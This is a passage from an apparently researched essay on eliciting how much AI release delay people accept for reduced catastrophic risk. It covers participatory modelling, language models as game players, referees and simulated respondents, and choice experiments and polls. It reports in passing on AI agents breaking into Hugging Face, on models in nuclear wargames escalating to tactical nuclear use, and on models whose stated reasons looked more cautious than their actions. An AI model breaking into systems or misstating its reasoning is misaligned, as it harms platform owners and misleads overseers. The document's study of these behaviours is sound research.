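A similar mismatch appeared in a survey of residents of Utrecht, in the Netherlands, about replacing gas heating. Van Uffelen, ten Caat and colleagues (2026), in *How to build a campfire?*, report that people who had given the most points to keeping costs low still generally chose individual heating, even though the screen showed that it cost more. Their written comments suggest that ideals such as freedom of choice outweighed the expense. In Longyearbyen too, people may have wanted clean and reliable energy more than they realised when they thought of it as a percentage, which would explain some of the gap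 there.

So neither 15% nor 91% is a reliable estimate of what residents would pay. A better follow-up would show each person the best system available for 15% extra, along with its effect on their own bill, and ask whether they would still keep their original design. People designing an AI policy could easily make the same mistake by setting every safety slider high and creating a five-year delay, even though they said they would accept one year at most.

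### An illustration: licensing advanced AI

The projects above all deal with land, water, climate or energy, not AI governance. The following is an invented example of how the cycle might work for a rule requiring developers to get a licence before releasing their most capable models.

D'Aquino, Le Page and colleagues (2003) describe the Senegalese work as having successive aims: first to reach an initial shared agreement, then to explore the consequences of different choices, and then to test regulations and work out enforcement. A licensing project could follow the same order.

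Regulators, developers and citizens would first list what they need. Developers might want a fixed deadline for licensing decisions, regulators might want enough staff to test each model, and citizens might want access to medical tools and someone to complain to when things go wrong. They would then play themselves in a game that simulates several years of licensing. A developer could split a product into parts that each fall below the licensing threshold, or release it abroad first. The regulator would have a limited number of testers, and citizens could decide which products to use.

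Modellers would code these moves and replay the game. If the simulated developers always waited patiently for approval, a real one could explain what her company would actually do in month seven. Once the group accepted the rules, it could compare policies such as these:

| Policy | Delay to each release | Chance of a serious accident within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | None | 6% |
| Six-month review | 0.5 years | 4% |
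| Twelve-month review | 1 year | 3.5% |

Each participant would choose privately. Someone who picks the six-month review accepts half a year's delay to remove two percentage points of risk but refuses another half-year to remove half a point. If she believes the table, her trade-off rate is between 0.25 years and 1 year per point. If she thinks the longer review would remove another two points, the same choice means her rate is at most 0.25 years per point.

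An agent-based model can help to separate such beliefs from preferences, because the modellers can run it again with each group's own estimates.

In a model of AI licensing built with developers and regulators, the accident estimates would be the weakest part. Herders who help build a grazing model can compare the simulated pasture with the real one. Developers and regulators could likewise check the model's queues, paperwork and evasions against their own experience, but none of them would have lived through the catastrophe that the licence is supposed to prevent, so they could agree on its probability and still be wrong.

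### Who is invited and who controls the model

Researchers make some of the most important choices before participants use the model. In Longyearbyen, participants couldn't choose coal because it conflicted with national climate policy, or nuclear power because the researchers thought even a small reactor would be too big for the town. Some residents asked for both anyway. The researchers also defined "vulnerability" using an index based half on imports and only a fifth on the weather, and they say these weights reflect their own view. About 49% of participants made vulnerability a priority, but the index didn't match the concerns of anyone who worried more about a windless winter than a late fuel ship.

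A model of AI deployment would need a similar index for "risk". Whoever decided how much weight to give job losses, misuse and loss of control would influence every trade-off participants made.

Van Uffelen and colleagues argue that inviting people to help doesn't make the result just, because participants may be misinformed or protecting their own interests, and some of the people affected are absent. They warn against "participation washing", in which an organisation defends a decision only by pointing out that stakeholders took part. They propose instead that the group treat justice as a question to discuss throughout, using the model as material for the discussion.

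The researchers tried this in one fairly privileged neighbourhood of Utrecht between February 2025 and April 2026. They used interviews and a workshop to identify the main dilemma, which was whether to let residents choose their own heating or steer them towards a faster transition. They then surveyed residents, modelled three policies and brought stakeholders back to discuss the results. In the model, individual choice required the most investment, while shared heat networks required the least but took up a lot of public space.

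The project ran into the problems it was meant to address. Men, homeowners, retired people, the highly educated and people over 45 were overrepresented among the 635 people who completed the survey. The municipality and a neighbourhood cooperative helped design the survey and insisted on keeping it local, so the researchers couldn't confront residents with views from the rest of the city. An AI developer with similar influence over the design of a licensing survey could limit it to its own customers.

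In the final workshop, participants used an arrow on the wall to show where they stood between individual freedom and steering. The arrow started at 6.42 out of 10, slightly towards steering, and moved much further that way during the discussion. The municipality felt this strengthened its mandate.

One arrow is weak evidence for that. Only seven stakeholders attended, yet the starting figure seems to be an average of twelve answers, so some researchers or project partners probably voted too. The researchers also added two statements to represent people outside the neighbourhood. One said that self-determination favours residents over the people climate change hurts most, and the other that heat pumps require more harmful mining than heat networks do. Both statements support steering, which participants had already been moving towards, but different statements on behalf of absent people might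 have moved the arrow less, or even back. Bonte and colleagues think it is hardly possible to evaluate how companion modelling affects participants in the field, and propose studying this in the laboratory.

Absent stakeholders matter even more for AI, since the decision to deploy it early affects people in other countries and people not yet born. Someone has to speak for them and choose which preferences to attribute to them, so several advocates with different views would be safer than one.

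Developers would also gain power from knowing things about their systems that they may not want to share. Barreteau and colleagues report that negotiations have failed when model building was not open to all stakeholders. If a developer won't reveal how it estimated an accident rate, the other participants could insist on running the model with a range of rates to see whether their preferred licence changes.

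## Language models as players, referees and stand-ins for people

Companion modelling takes several days, and the right people have to be free to attend. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the same game hundreds of times overnight. Researchers have used them in hybrid simulations, in which people and software both play or software referees the people, and in games with no people.

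The models do four different jobs:

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling an empty seat beside human players | The rules, a role and the conversation so far | Moves, messages and advice | The software steers the people whose choices the researcher wants to observe |
| Adjudicating moves | The scenario, a player's action and the arguments for and against it | A ruling, or the odds for a dice roll | The same action gets a different ruling the next time |
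| Drafting a model | A description of the problem in ordinary language | A list of the model's parts, then computer code | The draft includes goals that no stakeholder mentioned |
| Replacing respondents | A description of a person, or an interview with them, and a question | A simulated answer or choice | The answers sound plausible but vary less than real people's, or in different ways |

In the first three jobs, people can still make the choices a researcher wants to study, but in the fourth there are no human participants to object that an answer is wrong.

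### Teammates

*AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) turned a card game about responding to a cyberattack into a browser game in which one person works with several model-run teammates. The team picks a procedure each turn, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines whether it works. Four graduate students who tried it said they were more likely to use this version than the physical cards. This is slight evidence that someone can practise without assembling a group, but it isn't evidence about the quality of their decisions.

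Anwar and Liu instructed the teammates to teach. A teammate first waits, then asks questions, then gives hints, and can eventually reveal the whole solution. Such teaching would be a problem in a study of preferences, because if a teammate asks whether the player has thought about the patients who would benefit from an early release, the player's next choice partly reflects the question.

Researchers who only need a rival with known behaviour could write a few lines of code instead of using a language model. In the AI race game, they could pair participants with a program that always plays safe and tell them so in advance. They could then see who chooses unsafe development even without a threat from the other side.

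### Referees

Human facilitators differ in how they resolve the same action, so a model that rules the same way every time would be useful. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how consistently Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled on 378 player actions from nine scripted games. The games were about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In these games, a player states the odds of success, the adjudicator sets a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept every die roll the same, so only a different ruling could change an outcome.

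The models were less consistent when they had more freedom. Running the same model again changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when the rulebook set a target that the model could adjust, and 14% to 16% when the model set the target itself. In the latter case, using the other model for the second run added only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

If these rates held in a five-turn game of Intelligence Rising, with four teams each taking two policy actions per turn, a second run would change about two of the 40 outcomes under the first method and about six under the second.

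Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four models gave a different outcome from the rulebook on 40 of the 378 actions, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose by only 8. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and the number of times it appeared changed whenever Epstein reran a judge. Panel members could answer "not sure" in doubtful cases, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

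Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy. No human referees ruled on the same actions, so people might do better or worse. He was testing his own organisation's software, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

A referee also has to work out what a player intends. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), nine volunteers played tabletop role-playing games run by a model, and most reported that it often missed the intentions behind their actions. The developers had given the model only recent moves to keep it fast. In a policy game, such a referee could rule against a player who accepts a short delay now to secure a treaty three turns later.

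A persuasive player may also sway a model referee into a wrong ruling. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests for this by giving 22 models situations in which the rules settle the answer, varying the rhetorical style of the player's request, and counting the wrong rulings. Designers of policy games could copy this test.

The safest way to measure preferences would be to fix the odds in advance, show them to the players and use the model only to narrate what happens. Both the players and the researcher would then know how much risk the players were accepting.

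### Drafting a model from a description

Pei and colleagues tested using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to draft models of two hypothetical cases. In one, a community earns money from activities that pollute a lake, which may not recover if pollution passes a threshold. The language model first turns a written description into a list of quantities, decisions, uncertainties and goals. It then adds the perspectives of different stakeholders, combines everything into one model and writes the code.

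In the lake case, the language model's first draft treated the threshold as a fixed number, although it depends on how fast the lake recovers. One further prompt corrected this. When the researchers gave only a brief description of the other case, an electricity market, they needed four more prompts to get the draft right, partly to supply details such as how demand behaves. They could spot the gaps because they had written out the full problem beforehand. A group of regulators and citizens describing AI licensing for the first time would have no such description to check the draft against.

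The second step is riskier for anyone studying preferences. Pei and colleagues supplied only the names of two perspectives, "local community" and "environmental regulator", and the language model generated each one's goals and possible actions. They suggest that this might help when researchers can't involve every stakeholder, and it is a good way to notice who is missing. But if a draft assumes that patients want speed above all, any trade-off calculated from it is based partly on generated text rather than on patients' views. Modellers could label each goal with the person who proposed it and delete those that nobody adopts.

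### An audit before the race

Pham and colleagues, who include both of the researchers behind the paid race experiment, had language models play the same game in August 2026. A model can return a correctly formatted move without having kept track of the race, so they propose an audit before anyone interprets the moves:

1. Check that the software running the game applies the rules correctly.
2. Check that the model can recall the rules, work out the current state of the race, update it after a move and calculate payoffs.
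3. Reword the game without changing it and check that the model's choices stay the same.
4. Only then compare its sequences of moves with those of people.

They carried out the second step on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, collecting 685 answers to variations on 41 questions.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
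| Score the end of the race | 53.3% |
| Work out the current state | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The risk of a setback builds up over the race, so the dilemma depends on things the model usually got wrong. Asking it only to explain the rules would not have revealed this weakness. When the researchers included the result of the relevant calculation in the question, the model's accuracy across the numerical questions rose from 52.1% to 75.6%.

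Rewording the game also changed how the model played. In one test, the researchers told eight different stories around the same rules and replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Play differed from play in an abstract version of the game in six of the stories when P meant safe and in none when Q did, although the choice of letter gives a player who understands the game no reason to play differently. The largest gap in the rate of unsafe choices was 34 percentage points.

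Pham and colleagues treat this result cautiously. They hadn't fully separated the choice of letter from the order of the repetitions, and the model failed this version's comprehension test, getting only 12.5% of state updates right. The result shows that the model's choices can depend on wording, but it doesn't show what the model would choose if it could follow the race.

In a cleaner test, the share of unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8% when a card listed the immediate consequences of each move. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the card may have made little difference.

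The audit has a serious gap because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not among the models whose play Pham and colleagues then compared with people's. Qwen's failures don't disqualify those models, some of which are far more capable, but those models haven't passed the audit either. The same questions would also be worth asking the human participants, who chose unsafe development about as often at 90% risk as at 60%.

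### Seven models and 340 people

For the comparison, Pham and colleagues used seven endpoints, which are specific model versions that a provider offers as a service. Each endpoint produced 60 sequences of moves, and the paid experiment produced 340.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Predictive weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
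| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

For the last column, the researchers trained a separate statistical model to predict each player's choices, then calculated how much it relied on the rival's last move. The model's other inputs were the player's own last move, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number.

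GPT-5.4-nano resembled people in how often it chose unsafe, but not in when it did so. Its average was within two points of theirs, and it chose unsafe 58%, 50% and 57% of the time at the three risk levels, each within seven points of the human rate. However, its choices had little to do with what the rival had just done, which was the best predictor of people's choices. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences into eleven common patterns, 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none of them.

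By contrast, the rival's last move predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices about as strongly as it predicted people's, but Sonnet chose unsafe development less than half as often as people did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its average of 33% doesn't describe its behavior at either level. Its 43% in the last column is also misleading because two copies facing the same risk made the same moves, so the rival's move added little information to the statistical model beyond the risk level.

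These weights are only rough evidence about people, because the statistical model predicted their choices barely better than guessing.

An invented example shows why the difference matters even when the averages match. In one population, half the players always choose safe and half always choose unsafe. In another, half start safe and half start unsafe, and then everyone copies the rival's last move. Players meet at random for nine rounds. A regulator then forces one player in each pair to choose safe.

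| Population | Average rate of unsafe choices | The other player's rate after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habits | 50% | 50% |
| Copying | 50% | About 6% |

The rule has no effect on the unregulated player in the first population, but it nearly ends unsafe development in the second, because there the unregulated player copies the regulated one from the second round on. A researcher who had checked only that a model's average matched the human average couldn't tell which result to expect.

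People also varied much more than the models. The human participants showed all eleven patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

The design may exaggerate this difference because each model played against a copy of itself, while people played against strangers. A cautious person sometimes has to respond to an aggressive rival, but a cautious model facing its copy rarely does. Games between different models would show how much of the narrowness remains.

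Researchers might try to restore variety by telling each copy how much risk to accept. Pham and colleagues found that switching from the most cautious instruction to the least cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Since human participants' attitude to risk didn't predict how they played, these instructions would add a kind of variety that is absent from the human data.

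### Governments run by models

The first comparisons in geopolitical games used much older models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had language models play a wargame about a US-China conflict that human experts had also played. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion between players or only to give the team's actions. The simulations also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences, which are what a preference study tries to measure.

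*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) makes a similar comparison with six newer models. Groups of students at American universities had each played a government, company or other organisation in one of four crises. Each group chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from three to six options each time. The models received the same briefings and options.

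| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54% | 33% |
| Claude | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen | 32% | 27% |
| Grok | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time, so none of the models did clearly better than chance by the second round.

Solopova and colleagues conclude that models and people diverge as a crisis develops, but the decline in agreement may also reflect a change in scenarios between rounds. The wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, lasted only one round, which seems to explain why the number of choices fell from 63 in the first round to 45 in the second. Gemini matched the students on 34 of the first 63 choices (54%). If it matched them on all 18 wildfire choices, the most extreme case, it matched them on 16 of the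 other 45 (36%), close to its 33% in the second round. Comparing the rounds without the wildfire exercise would show how much of the decline is real.

A second group of students might also have disagreed with the first. It is hard to say whether 54% is low without knowing how often human groups match each other.

The models' stated reasons are a poor guide to their choices and might make them seem more cautious than they were. The models stressed stability, cooperation and reducing risk in their explanations, but all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

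### Nuclear crises and stated objectives

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

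Each model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in between 64% and 86% of its games. All-out nuclear war was rare, and two of the three cases happened because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. Even so, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it restrained.

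Contributors to War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy publication, offer another explanation for such results. They simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The model-run players avoided war when they set their own agendas, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, but they used nuclear weapons when the contributors told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that models may escalate because of the objective they receive rather than a general disposition.

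The researchers ran each of the three versions only a few times, which they say is too few to decide between the explanations. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which could explain some of the difference from Payne's games.

Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of games. The article instead gives 95% as the share of simulations with tactical nuclear use. Payne's figures for tactical use range from 64% to 86%, but each covers only one model's games, so they don't show in what share of all 21 games anyone used a tactical nuclear weapon.

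A model's objective and its disposition could both affect how it plays. The three models in Payne's tournament behaved differently in the same kind of game, which suggests that disposition matters, but GPT-5.2 also changed its behavior between scenarios, which suggests that the situation matters too. To separate the two effects, researchers could test each model with and without an objective, and with moves chosen from a menu or freely, running 30 games for each of the four combinations. If adding an objective made every model more aggressive, but some much more than others, both explanations would be partly right.

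A language model told to reach advanced AI first will probably release early in a simulated release decision. That choice would mostly reflect the instruction, much as the moves of a student playing the president of China reflect the role.

### Simulated respondents

In 2024 a team led by Joon Sung Park interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which tried to answer survey questions as each person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the model's answers matched people's real ones 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a person repeated 80% of her answers, a model meeting that standard would match 68% of them.

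A simulated person based on a two-hour life story is much better grounded than one based on a one-line description of a voter. The life story is less reassuring as a basis for simulating decisions about AI, because few people have ever considered how many months of delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk, and their life stories may not reveal what they would choose.

Later, more general tests of simulated respondents found weaknesses in reproducing variation between people and in answering new questions, both of which matter here. Pham and colleagues summarise several of these tests. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with large international surveys and found substantial gaps for individuals and subgroups. Cao and colleagues (2025) found that even models specialised for simulating surveys performed poorly on questions they hadn't seen. Simulated markets by del Rio-Chanona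 and colleagues (2025) reproduced the broad movements of human experiments, but with less variety in strategy. Lu and colleagues (2026) found that prompts alone reproduced real online customers' sequences of actions poorly.

A simulation can lead to the wrong policy conclusion if its citizens vary less than real people do. Suppose half the public would accept a four-year delay for a certain safety gain and the other half would accept none. The average is two years. If every simulated citizen accepts exactly two years, a proposed one-year delay gets unanimous support in the simulation but only 50% support in reality.

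Using language models as stand-ins for the public also creates a conflict of interest. The companies that train the leading models would be supplying the simulated people who say how long those companies should wait before releasing their next model. This could undermine trust in the result even if nobody had trained a model to favour early release.

### What repetition can fix

Running a model again costs little and reduces random error. If GPT-5-nano made 1,000 independent choices at its rate of 17%, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points, but the result would still be 39 points below the human average. War on the Rocks makes the same point about wargames, saying that repeating one model's runs measures that model precisely, including any bias it has.

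Using several models helps to reveal such biases but doesn't cancel them. The seven endpoints in the race game average about 51%, fairly close to the human 56%, but without the three Gemini models the average falls to about 32%. The close match depends on which models the researchers happened to include, and the method provides no basis for deciding how many copies of each would represent the public.

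Language models can play a game many times at low cost, which is more useful for finding faults in the game. Before the paid race experiment, simulated players with different strategies might have revealed that the rules gave losers no setback. They could also test whether the software crashes, whether one option is always best, or whether a scenario ends before the decision of interest. People can check each of these findings without assuming that the models behave like people.

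Pham and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Anthis and colleagues as treating simulation with language models as most defensible for pilot and exploratory work, unless researchers have validated it against the relevant population. For a study of AI deployment, a reasonable pilot would meet these conditions:

- The exact model and prompt have passed the audit, including the rewordings.
- The researchers have written down beforehand what they will use the results for, such as choosing which delays to offer.
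- They compare the spread of answers and the sequences of choices with human data, as well as the averages.
- People then make the choices from which the researchers calculate any trade-off rate.

The last condition also limits which decisions researchers can base on the pilot. If simulated players all reject a two-year delay and the researchers drop it from the study, they won't find out whether real participants would have accepted it, and a quarter of them might have. It would be safer to use the pilot to add options and clarify confusing ones, and to remove an option only after some people have seen it too.

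## Calculating trade-off rates from choices

To calculate a trade-off rate from a player's choices, researchers need to know what options the player saw and what the player expected each one to lead to. In the release decision described at the start, the impatient player, the sceptic and the racer all released immediately, but for different reasons, so their moves alone don't distinguish them.

### What a game must record

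| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every option available, including those players invented or turned down | A choice shows only that one option beat the others on offer |
| Each option's delay, risk and other features, as the player understood them | The researcher calculates a rate for a choice the player never thought they faced |
| Each player's own choice, made in private | A team's decision may reflect only its most persuasive member |
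| How much risk the player thinks each option removes, and what they expect a rival to do | Doubt or fear of a rival looks like indifference to the future |
| Whether the player chose as themselves or in a role, and with what goal | The rate belongs to an imaginary president or chief executive |

Whether people choose an option can depend on the alternative. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules. Voters preferred the ban by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails on their AI systems, they preferred that alternative to the ban by 47% to 38%. A researcher who knew only that someone had chosen the ban in the first question couldn't tell how that person would answer the second.

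Misunderstandings can be just as serious. If a policy carries a 4% risk of catastrophe over ten years and a player reads this as 4% a year, the player is weighing a total risk of roughly 34%. Asking players to restate the delay and risk in their own words before they choose would catch most such mistakes.

### Comparing goals two at a time

The simplest way to turn judgements into numbers is to ask a player to compare goals in pairs. Gürcan and colleagues do this to weight stakeholders' criteria in their climate model. A well-known version is the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s.

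Suppose a player says that avoiding a later catastrophe matters 3 times as much as avoiding near-term harm and 5 times as much as getting AI's benefits early. She also says that avoiding near-term harm matters twice as much as getting the benefits early. The researcher puts her answers in a grid, where each number is how many times as much the row's goal matters as the column's. The reverse comparisons are reciprocals, such as 1/3 for 3.

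| | Later catastrophe | Near-term harm | Early benefit | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later catastrophe | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Near-term harm | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Early benefit | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the first row's mean is the cube root of 15, or 2.47. The three means add up to 3.80, and dividing each by that total gives the weights.

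Her first and third answers together imply that catastrophe matters 3 × 2 = 6 times as much as early benefit, but she said 5. The consistency check measures whether a gap like this is small enough to ignore. With three goals, the researcher divides the direct answer by the implied one, which gives *r* = 5/6, and calculates

λ = 1 + ∛*r* + 1/∛*r* ≈ 3.004.

If the answers were perfectly consistent, λ would be exactly 3. The consistency index is (λ − 3) ÷ 2, or about 0.002. Dividing that by 0.58, roughly the average index for random answers about three goals, gives a consistency ratio of 0.003. By convention, researchers accept ratios up to 0.10.

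If she had said instead that early benefit matters twice as much as catastrophe, her answers would have been circular, with a ratio of 0.63. A facilitator could then show her the contradiction and ask which answer she wants to change. But a good ratio doesn't prove that a player thought about the question, since someone who answers "equally important" every time is perfectly consistent.

These weights can't yet be converted into a trade-off rate, because the questions didn't state how much catastrophic risk would be removed or how much sooner the benefits would arrive. If she was comparing the removal of a 6% risk with getting the benefits five years sooner, her weights imply that she would wait about 4.4 years for each percentage point of risk removed. If she had a 20% risk in mind, the same weights imply about 1.3 years. The questions therefore need to state both amounts. Even then, pairwise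 comparison is probably more useful for finding out which goals to include in a model than for estimating how long people would wait.

### Choosing between whole policies

In a choice experiment, people choose between complete policies, and the researcher works out afterwards how much each feature influenced them. The usual model gives each policy a utility, a score for how attractive it is. With delay in years and risk in percentage points, the utility might be

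*V* = −0.30 × delay − 0.60 × risk.

The two coefficients are negative because people dislike both delay and risk. The probability that someone chooses policy B over policy A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*V*_B − *V*_A))).

This is the logit model, which uses the same curve that the race models used to simulate developers copying one another's strategies. People don't always choose the policy with the higher utility, because they make mistakes and care about things the researcher left out. A computer estimates the coefficients by searching for the values that make the observed choices most probable.

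Say policy A releases a system now with a 6% risk, and policy B waits a year and cuts the risk to 4%. Their utilities are −3.6 and −2.7, so people choose B about 71% of the time. If B took four years instead of one, its utility would also be −3.6 and people would split evenly. Four years' delay is therefore worth two points of risk, and the general formula gives the same answer:

trade-off rate = −0.60 ÷ −0.30 = 2 years per percentage point.

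People with these coefficients would accept up to two years' delay to remove one point of risk. Halving both coefficients would leave this rate unchanged but make the choices noisier, and only 61% would choose the one-year delay.

Delay and risk have to vary separately. If every policy removes exactly one point of risk per year of delay, each extra year adds −0.30 + 0.60 = 0.30 to the utility. Coefficients of −0.10 and −0.40 would also add 0.30 and predict the same choices, but they imply a rate of 4 years per point instead of 2. This problem is likely in games where safety only ever improves with time. The options need to include some long delays that reduce risk only slightly and some short delays that reduce it a lot.

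The formula also assumes that each year of delay matters equally, as does each percentage point of risk. But people may care more about reducing risk from 1% to zero than from 6% to 5%, and they may discount distant years more than near ones. Researchers can test this assumption by estimating a separate coefficient for each level of delay and risk.

### How beliefs and rivals distort the rate

The logit model uses the numbers stated in the task, but participants choose according to how much risk they believe a delay removes. Each participant in the following table would accept two years of delay for every point of risk they thought the delay removed.

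| What the participant assumes | Coefficient on delay | Coefficient on stated risk | Calculated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is accurate | −0.30 | −0.60 | 2 years |
| Waiting removes only half the risk stated | −0.30 | −0.30 | 1 year |
| A rival has an 80% chance of releasing an equally dangerous system anyway, and the participant's company would lose a year's revenue by waiting | −0.30 | −0.12 | 0.4 years |
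| The rival is the same, but the participant counts only the public's gains and losses | −0.06 | −0.12 | 2 years |

In the last row, the rival's likely release means that the public loses less from waiting and that waiting achieves less, so both coefficients shrink by the same proportion and the rate stays correct. However, the participant chooses the one-year delay less consistently, about 54% of the time instead of 71%.

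People picture different rivals when they answer the same question. In June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults which country was further ahead in AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). China was chosen by 36% and the US by 12%, while 18% said they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Men were more likely than women to put the US ahead (18% to 7%). If men and women then accepted different delays in a game, these beliefs could explain part of the difference.

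Beliefs about risk also vary widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of more than 200 experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is very different from human extinction, so designers have to define the word in each task. If an expert thinks the true risk is ten percentage points higher than stated under both policies, she still sees the same difference between them, and her rate would be unbiased in the simple model above. Her rate could be biased if she doubts the stated difference itself.

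A choice between a 6% and a 4% risk might seem unrealistic to participants who think catastrophe is much more likely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for example, starts from judgements by the AI Futures Project that the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 40% if developers must first make a convincing case for safety. In the full-speed scenario, the monthly hazard rises about 250-fold in 18 months, so a task that offers a year's delay should specify the stage of development at which the delay would happen.

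Varying the rival's behaviour helps to separate these explanations. Researchers could tell participants in some tasks that the rival has agreed to wait and inspectors have confirmed it, and in others that the rival will release next month. If a participant's rate rises from 0.4 to 2 years when the rival waits, the low figure was due to the rival. The participant who believes only half the stated reduction would still have a rate of 1 year.

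To correct for that doubt, the researcher can vary the stated risk and also ask participants what they believe. Suppose the stated reduction rises from two points to four, and a participant's own estimate rises from one to two. Her estimate rises by half a point for each stated point, so the researcher divides her risk coefficient by 0.5, which gives −0.60 and the correct rate of 2 years. Without the question about belief, the researcher would conclude that she cares half as much about catastrophe as she actually does.

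Even a clearly displayed risk may have no effect on choices. In the paid race game, Fernández Domingos and Han found about the same rate of unsafe choices at 60% and 90% risk. A logit coefficient based on those two groups would be less than 0.001 in size per percentage point and have the wrong sign, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that participants didn't mind losing their money.

### Choice experiments on AI regulation

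In several large surveys, members of the public chose between approaches to AI regulation. None of the surveys described below varied both the length of a delay and the probability of a catastrophe, so their results can't be used to calculate how many years of delay people would accept for each percentage-point reduction in that probability.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals had three features:

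- The aim was either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. That figure understates the preference, because the two proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety in about 60% of cases. The other two features mattered much less, with people favouring government rules over company rules, and international rules over national ones, by roughly 3 points each.

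In a logit model, a 60–40 split means a coefficient of about 0.4 for safety. This can't be converted into years of delay because there is no coefficient per year to divide it by, and "innovation" could mean anything from a slightly better phone to a cure for cancer. Including a feature measured in units, such as years or pounds, would solve this. In *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, Gibbons (2025) plans to calculate how much British adults would pay for safeguards on one use of AI, and whether the amount depends on their trust in social workers and institutions such as local councils.

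The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US. It was weaker in India, and in China it was not statistically significant in the main analysis. People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity, so the 12 points reflect beliefs as well as values. In an exploratory comparison, highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Players of AI governance games often belong to this group, so their choices may not represent the public's.

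Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 people in six countries between June and August 2024. The survey presented proposed international agreements that varied in how many countries took part, who led the drafting, how enforcement would work and which problem the agreement covered. People preferred broad participation, leadership by the United Nations and some form of enforcement.

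They most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main concerns, but they gave the most support to agreements on personal data. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may think governance would work better for privacy. If so, this is another case where people's choices depend on what they believe a policy can achieve, and asking them to rank their worries would have been a misleading way to learn which agreements they support.

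### Polls that mention slower development

Some simpler polls come closer to the release decision. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of American adults in a Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead.

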